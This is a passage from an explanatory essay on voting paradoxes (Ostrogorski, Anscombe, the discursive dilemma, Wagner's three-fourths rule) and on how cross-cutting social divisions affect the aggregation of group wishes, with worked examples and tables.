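The issue-wise majority keeps some good properties even when another package beats it. Laffond and Laine (2009), in *Condorcet choice and the Ostrogorski paradox*, proved that it is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would benefit someone without harming anyone else. It also always belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of packages whose members beat every package outside the set. This is because, as in the repeals above, one can reach any other package from NNN by changing one answer at a time, and at every step the package with more majority answers beats the one with fewer. Laffond and Laine also found that the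 issue-wise majority can fail a more demanding test, because another package sometimes beats both the issue-wise majority and everything that the issue-wise majority beats.

Anyone can check the eight packages for three questions by hand, but 30 questions produce more than a billion. Baharav and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is co-NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. They also give a quick test for a condition, introduced by Laffond and Laine, that guarantees a Condorcet winner. The condition is that the questions can be put in an order, with some reworded to swap yes and no, so that each voter's yes answers form an unbroken run from one end. This would happen if people differed only in how far to the left or right they stood. The condition fails for the five voters, whose four different packages form one of the two basic patterns that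 rule it out.

### The discursive dilemma

The paradox resembles the discursive dilemma, which arises when a group's answers have to fit together logically. In one example, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract | Broke it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
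| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that he is not liable. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, distinguishes this contradiction from the Ostrogorski paradox, where the result depends on the level at which people combine their answers. Pigozzi nevertheless argues that the two problems have a similar structure and should be handled by the same procedure, and proposes one that computer scientists had developed for merging sets of beliefs.

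Grandi makes the similarity exact by treating the choice of party as a fourth question. Every voter follows the rule of answering yes to the fourth question if and only if they answer yes to most of the other three. In the opening example, the majority answers are no, no, no and yes, which breaks the rule even though all five voters follow it.

Grandi also shows when this can happen with an odd number of voters. Majority voting preserves a rule if the rule can be split into requirements that each involve at most two answers, such as "yes to the first or no to the second". If the majority result broke such a requirement, one majority would have voted against its first part and another against its second. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who would also have broken the requirement. Three majorities need not share a voter. Voters 1, 2 and 3 choose the all-yes party, voters 3, 4 and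 5 reject the bridge, and voters 2, 4 and 5 reject the library, but no voter does all three.

### Bundled questions and equal weights

Separate votes would prevent a party from enacting measures that most people oppose. They would also avoid bundling unrelated questions, which can be blamed for the paradox, since nobody should have to accept a car ban to get a bridge. Ostrogorski's criticism of party programmes supports this objection. In the example, though, separate votes lead to NNN, and three of the five voters would rather have YYY. These voters still have that preference when the votes are separate, but they are not asked about it.

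Separate votes can also produce a package that nobody wants. In an example from Grandi, three voters answer YNY, NYY and YYN on three measures. If the budget covers only two measures, each voter has chosen an affordable package. But every measure passes by two to one, so the group approves more spending than it can afford. The essay *Representatives, Referenda, and the Will of the People* finds certain paradoxes of collective decision-making "even more disturbing in direct than in representative systems". Voting on questions separately works worst when the questions depend on one another.

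The paradox does not depend on each voter giving the questions equal weight. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe*, assume equal weights for simplicity and note that this is usual in the literature. Suppose instead that all five voters agree on some unequal weights. Voter 1 disagrees with the all-yes party only about the car ban, and still supports that party as long as the car ban carries less than half the total weight. The same is true of voter 2 and the library, and of voter 3 and the bridge. The paradox therefore holds for any shared weights that give every question less than half the total. If one question counted for more than half, the paradox would disappear, but only because everybody would vote on that question alone.

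The objection has more force when people have different priorities. If voter 1 cared more about avoiding the car ban than about the bridge and the library together, they would switch parties and the all-no party would win three to two. One needs to know how much each answer matters to the person who gave it before treating a set of answers as a case of the paradox.

### Two candidates for a group's will

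A group whose members answer as the five voters do has two plausible sub-volitions: the all-yes programme, which most members favour overall, and the all-no programme, which matches the majority answer on each question. A procedure that works out what each group wants before combining the groups has to choose between them.

Suppose fifteen people form three groups of five, each with the same answers as the five voters. All three groups want every measure if each reports its allegiance, but they want no measures if each reports the majority view on each issue. An AI that looked for coherence among groups could therefore find complete agreement on either of two opposite programmes, depending on how it defined a group's will.

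Individualists and collectivists, another of the LessWrong commenter's pairs of classes, are groups defined by overall outlook. If a collectivist is someone who gives the collectivist answer to most questions, 60% of humanity could be collectivists even though, on each question, 60% of people reject the collectivist answer. Knowing which class is larger would therefore not tell us what most people want on any particular question.

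The totals for each question do not reveal the conflict either. If two voters had answered YYY and the other three NNN, every question would still have come out two to three, but the all-no party would also have won the election. Finding out whether a group's allegiance contradicts its answers requires knowing how each member answered all the questions.

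## Checking who loses on most questions: Anscombe's paradox

A group can settle every question by majority vote and still leave most of its members on the losing side of most questions. Elizabeth Anscombe published this result in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). The five voters from the last section are an example. When they vote separately on the bridge, the library and the car ban, they reject each by three votes to two.

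| Voter | Answers | Bridge | Library | Car ban | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YYN | lost | lost | won | 2 |
| 2 | YNY | lost | won | lost | 2 |
| 3 | NYY | won | lost | lost | 2 |
| 4 | NNN | won | won | won | 0 |
| 5 | NNN | won | won | won | 0 |

Three of the five voters lose on two of the three questions. Mbih and Valeu quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who described the same thing happening in a committee, where most members may be outvoted on most occasions.

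With five voters and three questions, this is the only pattern that produces the paradox, apart from renumbering the voters or swapping yes and no in a question's wording. If the questions are worded so that no wins each one, each has at most two yes answers, for a total of at most six. The paradox requires three voters who each lose on at least two questions, which takes all six. So the yes answers must be spread as they are here, and the other two voters must answer no to every question.

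Anscombe's paradox does not involve parties. It means that the issue-wise majority would lose a vote against its exact opposite. When one answer wins every question, Anscombe's paradox is the same as the strict Ostrogorski paradox. Otherwise, either paradox can occur without the other. In the last section's three-voter example (YNN, NNY and YNY), the party vote contradicts the majority answers on two questions, but no voter disagrees with the issue-wise majority, YNY, on more than one question.

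Rewording two of the three questions put to the five voters gives the opposite case. Suppose the town asks whether to do without a bridge and whether to keep cars in the centre. The answers become NYY, NNN, YYN, YNY and YNY, which is one of Mbih and Valeu's examples with the voters in a different order. The same three people still each lose on two questions. But a party promising yes to everything now wins by four to one. Yes also wins two of the three questions, so the party vote and the separate votes agree.

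### Anscombe's argument about democracy

Anscombe asked what justifies majority rule. Gornahoor's *Majority Rule*, a partisan blog post, quotes several passages from her argument. She calls a decision stupid if the people who wanted it would rather not have it once they get it. Majorities sometimes make such decisions when one person in charge would have chosen better, so greater wisdom cannot justify majority rule. The alternative is that taking part in a decision is valuable in itself, a theory she calls "mystical", according to the post.

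Fairness is another possible justification for majority rule. If people on a bus disagree about where to go, it seems fair to follow the majority, because more people get their way than not. The paradox weakens this argument when the passengers make several trips, because most of them may be disappointed on most trips even though the majority gets its way on each one.

Anscombe concludes that a tyrant could damage the interests of any group "while truthfully claiming democratic support for his measures". The example of the five voters shows how. A ruler who wanted to frustrate voters 1 to 3 could hold three separate votes and carry out the majority's decision on each. A ruler who wanted to frustrate voters 4 and 5 could put all three measures into one bill, which would pass by three to two.

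A defender of majority voting can reply that somebody has to lose. The issue-wise majority contradicts six of the fifteen answers, and any other package would contradict more. In the last section's variant, where two people answer YYY and three answer NNN, the paradox disappears, but two people get nothing they wanted, so the absence of the paradox doesn't prove that a result is fair. J. L. Gorman took up the problem in the same journal two years after Anscombe, in *A Problem in the Justification of Democracy*.

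### Ten ways to divide five people

There are ten ways to divide the five voters into a group of three and a group of two. In a size-weighted count, the group of three determines the whole result.

| Group of three | Divisions | Result | Answers satisfied | People who win on most questions | Fewest wins for any person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | yes to all three | 6 of 15 | 3 | 0 |
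| Two of voters 1–3, with voter 4 or 5 | 6 | yes to exactly one | 8 of 15 | 4 | 0 |
| One of voters 1–3, with voters 4 and 5 | 3 | no to all three | 9 of 15 | 2 | 1 |

If three of the five were women and two were men, counting by sex could produce three new measures, one new measure or none, depending only on which three were women.

As in the choice between the two parties, the all-yes result gives more people most of what they want, while the all-no result matches more of the individual answers. Only the all-no result gives everyone at least one answer they wanted.

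Each result with one yes satisfies eight answers and lets four people win on most questions, so it is better than the all-yes result in both respects. Compared with the all-no result, it satisfies one fewer answer but gives two more people most of what they want. The remaining person loses all three votes. For example, if voters 1, 2 and 4 form the larger group, the town gets only the bridge, and voter 3 wanted the library and the car ban but not the bridge.

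Checking a single question would understate the risk that grouping reverses a majority. The bridge, the library and the car ban each win in only three of the ten divisions, but seven of the ten divisions reverse the pooled majority on at least one question.

Voters 1 to 3 also have a reason to form a group, because each of them wins one question when counted individually and two as a group of three. Weighting groups by size can also encourage them to compete for members. Anscombe knew of a university that gave its departments seats in the governing assembly in proportion to their numbers. The large departments then expanded whenever they could and blocked the growth of the small ones, or even shrank them.

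### The rule of three-fourths

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, proved that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides contain, on average across the questions, at least three quarters of the voters.

The proof counts losing answers. Suppose N people vote on K questions. If the paradox occurs, more than N/2 people each lose on more than K/2 questions, so there are more than

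N/2 × K/2 = NK/4

losing answers. But if the winning sides average at least 3N/4 people, the losing sides average at most N/4, and there are at most NK/4 losing answers. The two conditions contradict each other. (The same kind of count gave the one-quarter limit on winning minorities.)

Wagner generalised the rule in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984) by replacing the two halves with fractions α and β, both between 0 and 1. If the winning sides average at least (1 − αβ)N people, at most βN people can lose on more than αK questions. The proof is the same. If more than βN people each lost on more than αK questions, there would be more than αβNK losing answers, which that average rules out. Setting both fractions to a half gives the rule of three-fourths.

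| Guarantee | α | β | Average winning side needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most half the people lose on more than half the questions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| At most half the people lose on more than a quarter of the questions | 1/4 | 1/2 | 87.5% |
| At most a tenth of the people lose on more than half the questions | 1/2 | 1/10 | 95% |

The three-quarters threshold can't be lowered much for large groups. In the last section's case of 101 voters and 101 questions, the paradox can still occur when the winning sides average 74.5%, because it needs only 2,601 of the 10,201 answers to be on the losing side. Small groups need less agreement to rule out the paradox. With five voters and three questions, it requires six losing answers out of fifteen, so any average above 60% excludes it.

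The average depends on which questions are on the agenda. Suppose the five voters also decide whether to repair a gas leak and whether to keep the fire station, and all five say yes to both. The winning sides now average 3.8 people out of five, or 76%. Voters 1 to 3 now lose on two questions of five instead of two of three, so the paradox disappears, even though the votes on the bridge, the library and the car ban are the same. People agree on many matters that nobody would normally put to a vote, so how much we learn from a report that few people lose on most questions depends on which questions it counted.

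Baharav and colleagues give a stricter test, which requires a majority of at least three quarters on every question. If a result passes, no other package beats the issue-wise majority. This is because only the questions on which two packages differ matter in a vote between them, and Wagner's argument can be applied to those questions alone. The five voters fail this test because the majority against the bridge is only 60%, and adding unanimous questions does not change that.

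Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, call Wagner's rule one reason why some constitutional amendments need a three-quarters majority. But requiring that majority does not ensure that the winning side is that large. If the same 70% of voters want three amendments and all three fail to reach 75%, then 70% of the voters lose every time. Wagner's rule concerns the size of the side that gets its way, which here is only 30%.

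Constantinescu and Wattenhofer report that Laffond and Laine proved the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of the questions. The five voters don't meet this condition, because every pair except voters 4 and 5 differs on two of the three questions.

### How often the paradoxes occur

Mbih and Valeu calculated the frequency of both paradoxes under two models. The first is impartial culture, the coin-tossing model from the section on single questions. The second is impartial anonymous culture, which uses only the number of people who chose each package and assumes that every possible set of these numbers is equally likely.

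With five voters and three questions, the paradox's frequency depends on whether we distinguish the voters by name. Five named people can answer in 8⁵ = 32,768 ways. The paradox requires three of the five (10 choices) to each hold a different one of the three mixed packages (6 arrangements), and the outcome can be any of the eight possible ones. That gives 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 cases, or 1.5%. If names do not matter, there are 792 distributions, and the paradox occurs in 8 of them, or 1.0%.

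For three questions and a very large number of voters, Mbih and Valeu found these frequencies under the anonymous model:

- Anscombe's paradox occurs in 3.125% of cases.
- The weaker version of the Ostrogorski paradox occurs in 17.1875%.
- Both occur together in about 0.78%.

They coincide only when the same answer wins all three questions. That happens in two of the eight possible outcomes, so the last figure is a quarter of the first.

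Under the coin-tossing model, Anscombe's paradox is slightly more common for three questions, with a limit of 1/24, or about 4.2%. To derive this, write +1 for yes and −1 for no. A voter with the answers a, b and c leans towards yes or no overall according to

(a + b + c − abc)/2,

which is always +1 or −1. Let A, B, C and D be the totals of a, b, c and abc over all voters. The paradox occurs when D has the same sign as the product ABC and |D| is greater than |A| + |B| + |C|. For the five voters, A, B and C are each −1 and D is −5, so both conditions hold.

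With many coin-tossing voters, the four totals behave like independent normal variables with the same spread, so every direction in four-dimensional space is equally likely. For a given sign of D, the directions in which |D| exceeds the combined sizes of the other three pass through one of the 24 identical cells of a regular four-dimensional solid, the 24-cell, and so make up 1/24 of all directions. Counting both signs, the chance that |D| is large enough is 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. D has the right sign in half of these cases, so the overall chance is 1/24.

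Anscombe's paradox becomes rarer as the number of questions grows. In Mbih and Valeu's simulations of the anonymous model with 99 voters, it occurred in 1.8% of cases with five questions, 0.8% with seven and 0.16% with eleven. With four questions it almost disappeared, because a voter must lose on at least three of the four to lose on most. The weaker Ostrogorski paradox became more common as the number of questions grew, and Mbih and Valeu conjecture that its frequency approaches 27% or 28%. They also suspect that Kelly mistakenly measured Anscombe's paradox in earlier simulations, because Kelly's figures closely match their own results for Anscombe's paradox under coin-tossing.

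These percentages are not forecasts for real populations. The paradox never occurs if people's answers follow a single left–right line, as in Laffond and Laine's condition from the last section, but it is certain if people form large blocs with the same packages as the five voters.

### What separate votes leave out

As in the last section, the totals for each question don't show which answers came from the same person. Five voters can produce exactly two yes answers to a question in ten ways, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to produce two yes answers to each of three questions. In 60 of these, most voters lose on most questions. The other 940 produce the same three totals without the paradox.

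In *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (2001), Donald Saari and Katri Sieberg developed a geometric method for finding all the sets of individual answers that could produce the results of separate votes, or the result of a vote on a bundled bill. They also use it to compute how likely different explanations are. They attribute the problems with such votes to an "unanticipated loss of available information".

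Saari and Sieberg use the same loss to explain two better-known results. One is Simpson's paradox, in which a statistical pattern found in each part of a population disappears or reverses in the whole. The other is Arrow's theorem, that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

The town can easily keep some of the otherwise lost information by printing all three questions on one ballot paper. Officials can then count how many people chose each of the eight packages and find out whether the paradox has occurred. Nobody can reconstruct the packages if the town holds three secret ballots on different days.

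### Results that keep majority support

If most people would reject the issue-wise majority as a whole, the group may want a package close to it that most people would accept. Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) asked in *The Price of Majority Support* how close such a package can be. In their model, a person supports a package if they agree with it on at least half the questions, and a package has majority support if at least half the people support it.

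Whenever a package lacks majority support, its exact opposite has it. For the five voters, NNN lacks majority support, so YYY has it, even though YYY contradicts the majority on every question. Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved that with t questions, there is always a package with majority support that agrees with the majority on at least (t + 1)/2 questions, rounded up. For three questions this means two, and YNN, NYN and NNY all qualify. Six of the ten divisions above produce one of these three packages.

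The proof averages a score over all voters. With three questions, suppose no is the majority answer to each. Give a voter three points for supporting NNN and one point each for supporting YNN, NYN and NNY. A voter who answers NNN supports all four packages and scores 6. Voters with two, one or no majority answers score 4, 2 and 0, so the score is always twice the number of majority answers. At least half of all answers agree with the majority, so the average score is at least 3. If fewer than half the voters supported each package, the average would be below 3. At least one package therefore has the support of at least half the voters. The five voters score 2, 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 18. NNN contributes 6 points from its two supporters, and the other three packages contribute 4 points each.

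No better guarantee is possible, as an example with nine questions and 17 voters shows. Eight voters give the majority answer to every question. Each of the other nine gives the majority answer to only one question, a different one for each voter. If a package follows the majority on six or more questions, each of these nine voters agrees with it on at most four, so all nine, a majority, reject it. A package with majority support can therefore follow the majority on at most five questions.

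In that example, departing from the majority on a question satisfies only one fewer answer, because every question is decided by nine votes to eight. Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore also compared how many individual answers a package satisfies with how many the issue-wise majority satisfies. With three questions, the best package with majority support always satisfies at least 5/6 as many. The worst case resembles the five voters on a larger scale. Suppose 50 people answer NNN and 17 people choose each of the three mixed packages. NNN, the issue-wise majority, satisfies 201 answers but has only 50 supporters out of 101. YNN satisfies 168 answers, or 83.6% as many, and has 84 supporters. For more than a thousand questions, numerical results show that the guaranteed share is at most about 79%, with a lower limit within 11 percentage points of that.

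Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved that these packages exist but gave no efficient way to find them. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer published one a year later. Their simplest method, for an odd number of questions, picks random packages that agree with the majority on more than half the questions and checks whether each survives a vote. It usually succeeds quickly unless the voters are evenly split on every question. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also treat people who agree with a package on exactly half the questions as abstaining, whereas Fritsch and Wattenhofer count them as supporters. Deciding whether a package with majority support can agree with the majority on even one more question than the guaranteed number is NP-hard, so again no fast method is likely.

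Majority support only means that a package does not lose to its exact opposite. YNN beats NYY by four to one, but it lost to NNN in the last section's cycle of votes. Baharav and colleagues point out that a package that defeats the issue-wise majority may be so hard to find that nobody needs to worry about a challenge. A compromise is easy to beat, because restoring any majority answer it gave up is enough. A group that adopts YNN must therefore agree not to reopen the questions one at a time.

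### When people care about different questions

In these results, every question counts equally for everyone, but people's priorities differ. Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that found large differences in priorities between supporters of the two main American parties. Some voting advice applications, such as Smartvote, already let users indicate how important each issue is to them.

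If everyone shares the same weights, the earlier results mostly hold. Some package always beats or ties with its opposite and agrees with the issue-wise majority on questions carrying more than half the total weight. The rule of three-fourths also holds, with weights in place of numbers of answers, even if each person has different weights. This is because if more than half the people each lost on more than half their own weight, more than a quarter of the total weight would be on the losing side.

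The guarantee of a nearby compromise fails when people weight the questions differently. Baharav and colleagues proved that even with only two sets of weights, every package with majority support can be arbitrarily far from the issue-wise majority. A town of 100 people with two questions shows how.

| People | The only question they care about | Bridge | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | bridge | yes | no |
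| 44 | bridge | no | no |
| 5 | library | no | yes |
| 5 | library | no | no |

The issue-wise majority rejects both projects, by 54 to 46 on the bridge and 95 to 5 on the library. Only 49 people support this package: the 44 opponents of the bridge who care about the bridge and the five opponents of the library who care about the library. Building only the library also gets 49 supporters, because it replaces the last five with five others. Every package with majority support therefore includes the bridge, even though most people oppose it and it carries 90% of the town's total weight. With 496, 494, 5 and 5 people in the four rows, the bridge's share of the weight rises to 99%.

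It is not obvious that the town should regret this. Among the people who care about the bridge, a narrow majority wants it, and the issue-wise majority opposes it only because the votes of ten indifferent people count in full. When voters share the same weights, only an issue-wise majority can be a Condorcet winner, but here the package with the bridge and no library is one. In a direct vote between that package and the issue-wise majority, the ten abstain and the package wins 46 to 44. If the ten cared even slightly about the bridge, they would vote against it, and the package would lose 54 to 46.

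## Choosing among divisions that cut across one another

In the earlier examples, someone had already chosen the floors, regions or age bands. But people belong to many groups at once, so anyone who combines wishes through groups has to choose which division to use. Two divisions are reinforcing if people who share a group in one usually share a group in the other, and cross-cutting if they often don't. Region and religion reinforce each other in a country where the north is Protestant and the south is Catholic, but cut across each other if both religions are equally common in both regions.

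In *Soziologie* (1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that each group a person joins makes their combination of groups rarer, so several memberships together can single out an individual when no one membership could. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset applied the idea to politics in *Political Man* (1960). He argued that democracy is more likely to be stable where affiliations cut across one another, because people whose colleagues, neighbours and fellow worshippers support different parties have reasons to be moderate.

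In 1967 Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan named four divisions that had shaped the party systems of Western Europe: centre against periphery, church against state, landowners against industry, and employers against workers. But according to *Cleavage Theory* (Marks and colleagues, 2021), the closed social circles that once tied voters to parties have broken up as religion declined, work became more varied and people moved more often. A division that described most people's loyalties in 1967 may now group people who have little in common.

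### The argument for arbitrariness

Someone who thinks that a grouped result is arbitrary can argue as follows:

1. Everyone belongs to many groups.
2. The different ways of grouping people do not coincide.
3. Different groupings can give different results from the same wishes.
4. A result obtained from one grouping therefore needs a reason for using that grouping.

The fifteen-person table illustrates the second and third steps, because yes wins by region but no wins by age band. An official who counts by region and announces that the people want yes fails to mention that the result depends on the choice to count by region.

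Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, complains that studies of social diversity usually consider only one division, most often ethnicity, and that many never justify the choice. A study that considers only ethnicity treats two countries with the same ethnic mix as equally diverse, even if each ethnic group has its own religion in one country and religion cuts across ethnicity in the other.

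The argument's conclusion is weaker than the word "arbitrary" suggests, since it allows that some groupings may be better than others and that someone could have a reason to prefer one. For example, if each region has to carry out the decision itself, that may be a reason to count by region. But the reason has to favour the chosen grouping over its rivals. Caring about their region is not enough if people care just as much about their generation. The LessWrong commenter gave no such reason for the pairs of classes.

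### When the choice makes no difference

The argument fails at its second step if two divisions coincide, because the same groups always give the same result. Divisions that almost coincide can give different results. Suppose a first-floor tenant who wants dogs swaps flats with a third-floor tenant who does not. Seven of the nine tenants stay where they were, but the first floor now opposes dogs by two to one. The third floor still opposes them, by the same margin, so the group-first majority changes from allowing dogs to banning them.

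The argument also makes no practical difference if every plausible division gives the same answer. Sometimes the pooled count alone shows this. As the section on single questions showed, an option cannot win a size-weighted count unless more than a quarter of the population supports it. So if at least three quarters of people want something, it wins under every size-weighted division with a single layer of groups, and there is no need to list the plausible ones.

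With closer counts, someone has to try the divisions. A full count of the 32,768 possible sets of answers in the fifteen-person example gives these totals:

| Results by region and by age band | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the pooled majority | 25,568 | 78.0% |
| Only one matches it | 5,880 | 17.9% |
| Both reverse it | 1,320 | 4.0% |

If everyone answered by tossing a coin, choosing region rather than age would therefore change the result in about 18% of cases. The third step of the argument is only that groupings can disagree, and here they usually agree. But their agreement is not a reliable sign of what most people want. In the 1,320 cases in the last row, both divisions give the answer that most people oppose.

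### Measuring how far two divisions cross

The theory that reinforcing divisions make democracies unstable was popular before anyone could test it properly. *Rae and Taylor's Measure of Intensity*, a comment on Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor's book, notes that the discussion had until then been "carried on largely in intuitive terms". In 1970, Taylor and Rae, who later helped to name the Ostrogorski paradox, proposed measuring cross-cutting as the share of all pairs of people who are in the same group under one division but in different groups under the other.

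Fifteen people form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. Each region contains three pairs, so 5 × 3 = 15 pairs share a region. Each age band contains ten, so 3 × 10 = 30 pairs share an age band. No pair shares both, and the measure is

(15 + 30)/105 = 45/105 = 42.9%.

Selway writes the denominator of this measure as N(N − 1), which counts every pair twice, once in each order. The numerator must then also count its pairs twice, which gives 90/210, the same share.

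Selway's own measure uses statistical independence. Two divisions are fully cross-cutting if knowing a person's group in one tells us nothing about their group in the other. For each combination of groups, such as young people in region 1, let O be the number of people in it and E the number we would expect if the divisions were independent. The measure is

1 − √(χ²/(nm)), where χ² is the sum of (O − E)²/E over all combinations.

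Here n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of groups in whichever division has fewer. The square root is a standard statistic called Cramér's V. It runs from 0 for independent divisions to 1 when a person's group in the division with more groups always determines their group in the other. In the fifteen-person table, the expected number of people in each combination is 3 × 5 / 15 = 1, which matches the actual number. So χ² is 0 and Selway's measure is 1, the maximum.

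The two numbers differ because Rae and Taylor's measure also depends on how many groups there are and how large they are. In a large population with two independent divisions into a and b equal groups, it is

1/a + 1/b − 2/(ab).

This gives 50% for two groups crossed with two, 40% for five crossed with three, and 18% for ten crossed with ten, although Selway's measure is 1 in all three cases. The percentage falls because, with many small groups, most pairs of people share neither group, and the formula doesn't count those pairs. The figure for the fifteen people is 42.9% rather than 40% because the formula assumes a large population. Selway's example of the effect is two ethnic groups spread evenly over three religions. The paper reports 0.33 for it, which appears to be a slip, since the formula gives 1/2 + 1/3 − 2/6 = 0.5.

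Selway applies the measure to a 1996 survey of 1,088 people in Switzerland. Protestants and Catholics were both common among German and French speakers, but 185 of the 188 Italian speakers were Catholic. The χ² for language and religion is 381.2 and m is 4, so the measure is 1 − √(381.2/4,352), or 0.70. By Selway's regional averages, language or ethnicity cuts across religion most in Latin America and the Caribbean (0.90) and least in Eastern Europe (0.61), where many ethnic groups have their own church.

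Neither measure shows whether two divisions will give different answers, because neither uses people's wishes. Some of the earlier examples make this clear:

| Divisions compared | Rae and Taylor | Selway | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five regions and three age bands | 42.9% | 1 | opposite |
| The three floors before and after the swap | 22.2% | 0.25 | opposite |
| Five regions and fifteen groups of one | 14.3% | 0 | opposite |
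| One group of fifteen and fifteen groups of one | 100% | undefined | always the same |

In the third row, each group has only one member and so falls within a single region. The divisions therefore count as completely reinforcing on Selway's measure, although their results differ. In the last row, Rae and Taylor's measure reaches its maximum for two divisions that always give the same result. The measures are useful for describing a society, but anyone who wants to know whether the choice of division affects a decision has to count the votes under each division.

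### Which division people act on

Selway's measure also assumes that every division matters equally in politics. If people cared about only one division, that might be a reason to group them by it, but which division they act on varies between countries and can change within a few months.

In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), Daniel Posner compared villages close to the border between Zambia and Malawi, where Chewas and Tumbukas live on both sides. The cultural differences between the two groups are the same in both countries, but they are political allies in Zambia and opponents in Malawi. Posner attributed this contrast to group size. Both groups are large enough in Malawi to be worth mobilising in national politics, while in Zambia both are small, and politicians gain more by treating them as one eastern bloc. Two countries are a small basis for a general theory,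 and they differ in more than the size of these groups, but the comparison rules out cultural difference as a sufficient explanation for the groups' opposition.

Posner had also noticed in Zambia that people could describe the same officials in different ways. MIT News reports that many residents complained in 1993 that Bemba speakers controlled the government, but the officials they named called themselves Bisa, Lunda, Chishunga or Mambwe, which are tribes within the Bemba-speaking population. The tribes subdivide the language group, as single residents subdivide the regions in the table above. A count by tribe and a count by language could therefore disagree even though the two divisions do not cut across each other.

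In *Political Competition and Ethnic Identification in Africa* (2010), Eifert, Miguel and Posner tested whether elections affect which groups people identify with. They used 35,505 responses from 22 Afrobarometer surveys in ten countries between 1999 and 2004. Interviewers asked people which group, other than their nationality, they felt they belonged to "first and foremost". About 31% named an ethnic group, meaning a tribe or language group, and 36% named a class or occupation.

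Eifert and colleagues compared surveys taken in the same country at different distances from a presidential election, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the results. In very closely contested elections, the share of people who named an ethnic group rose by 1.8 percentage points for each month closer to the election, or almost 22 points over a year. The share who named a class or occupation fell by about one point a month. Both effects shrank as the winner's margin grew, and the effect on ethnic identity disappeared at a margin of about 40 points.

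The effect in a typical election was much smaller than the headline figure, because the average margin in these countries was 32 points. If the effect declines in a straight line as the margin grows, it was about 0.4 points a month at that average. The evidence on timing also comes from only 22 surveys, however many people each one questioned. The result held, though, when Eifert and colleagues left out any one country. They report that Thomas Bossuroy found similar results among 32,492 city dwellers in seven French-speaking West African countries.

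The survey question excluded national identity, which may matter more to many people than the identities it listed. Just before Kenya's December 2007 election, only 10% of 1,207 eligible voters put their ethnic identity above being Kenyan. Eifert and colleagues also found that members of large ethnic groups were no more likely than members of small ones to identify ethnically. This can be reconciled with Posner's explanation by size if size affects which groups politicians bring together and not how strongly people feel about their own group.

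An experiment in Mali examined how a tie between ethnic groups can weaken the effect of ethnicity on voting. Ethnicity predicts votes poorly there, and parties do not follow ethnic lines. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, suspected that this was partly due to cousinage, a tradition of joking relationships between people with certain surnames, often from different ethnic groups. They asked people to judge a hypothetical candidate and randomly varied the candidate's surname, which revealed both ethnicity and any cousinage tie. People preferred candidates from their own ethnic group, but they also preferred candidates with a cousinage tie, which could make up for belonging to another group.

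Because the surnames were random, the experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between countries could. But it measured opinions of an imaginary candidate, and real elections also involve parties, money and reputations. Politics can also shape the divisions. Robertson and Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,700 people in Kyrgyzstan in 2010 and 2011, a few months after serious ethnic violence. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, they describe the relationship between the country's divisions and its politics as highly dynamic.

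These findings weaken the case for grouping people by whatever division they care about most. Asking people about their identity just before a close election could produce different groups from asking a year earlier. Politicians who "play the ethnic card" may have caused part of this change, as Eifert and colleagues point out, but voters may also have realised without prompting that the winner would favour certain groups. If politicians did contribute, a rule that followed the most prominent division would let them help choose the groups used to combine people's wishes.

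### Cross-cutting preferences and majority cycles

Lipset's claim that cross-cutting divisions make democracy stable seems to conflict with social choice theory, where a result is stable if no other option can beat it. Pluralists see democracy as competition among many overlapping groups. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) observed that the patterns of preference pluralists praise for stability are essentially those that social choice theorists associate with instability.

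For example, in a population of 100 people, 60 live in the north and 40 in the south. In each region, 60% are young and 40% are old, so region and age are fully cross-cutting. The north wants a road, and the young want a school.

| People | Road | School | Cares more about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 northern young | yes | yes | either |
| 24 northern old | yes | no | stopping the school |
| 24 southern young | no | yes | stopping the road |
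| 16 southern old | no | no | either |

Majority votes among the three options form a cycle. The road alone beats building nothing by 60 to 40, with the votes of the north. Building both projects beats the road alone by 60 to 40, with the votes of the young. But building nothing beats building both by 64 to 36, because everyone except the northern young opposes at least one project and would give up the other to avoid it.

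If the divisions reinforced each other, with sixty northern young and forty southern old, there would be no cycle. Building both would beat every alternative by 60 to 40, and the same forty people would lose on everything. Miller argues that this is the more dangerous kind of stability. When majorities cycle, people who lose one vote can hope to win a later one, so they have a reason to keep to the rules. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985) resolve the apparent contradiction by distinguishing six meanings of stability. They read Miller as claiming that instability in the majority's choices supports stability in the political system, meaning a general willingness to accept its rules.

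Cross-cutting divisions make cycles possible but don't guarantee them. If the northern old cared more about getting the road, and the southern young about getting the school, building both would beat building nothing by 84 to 16 and building either project alone by 60 to 40. There would be no cycle, so the sixteen people who are both southern and old would lose on both questions without another chance to win. In both versions of the example, each person's view of the school is the same with or without the road. Such preferences are called separable, and Miller returned to their role in the argument in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992).

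### Who sets the order of the votes

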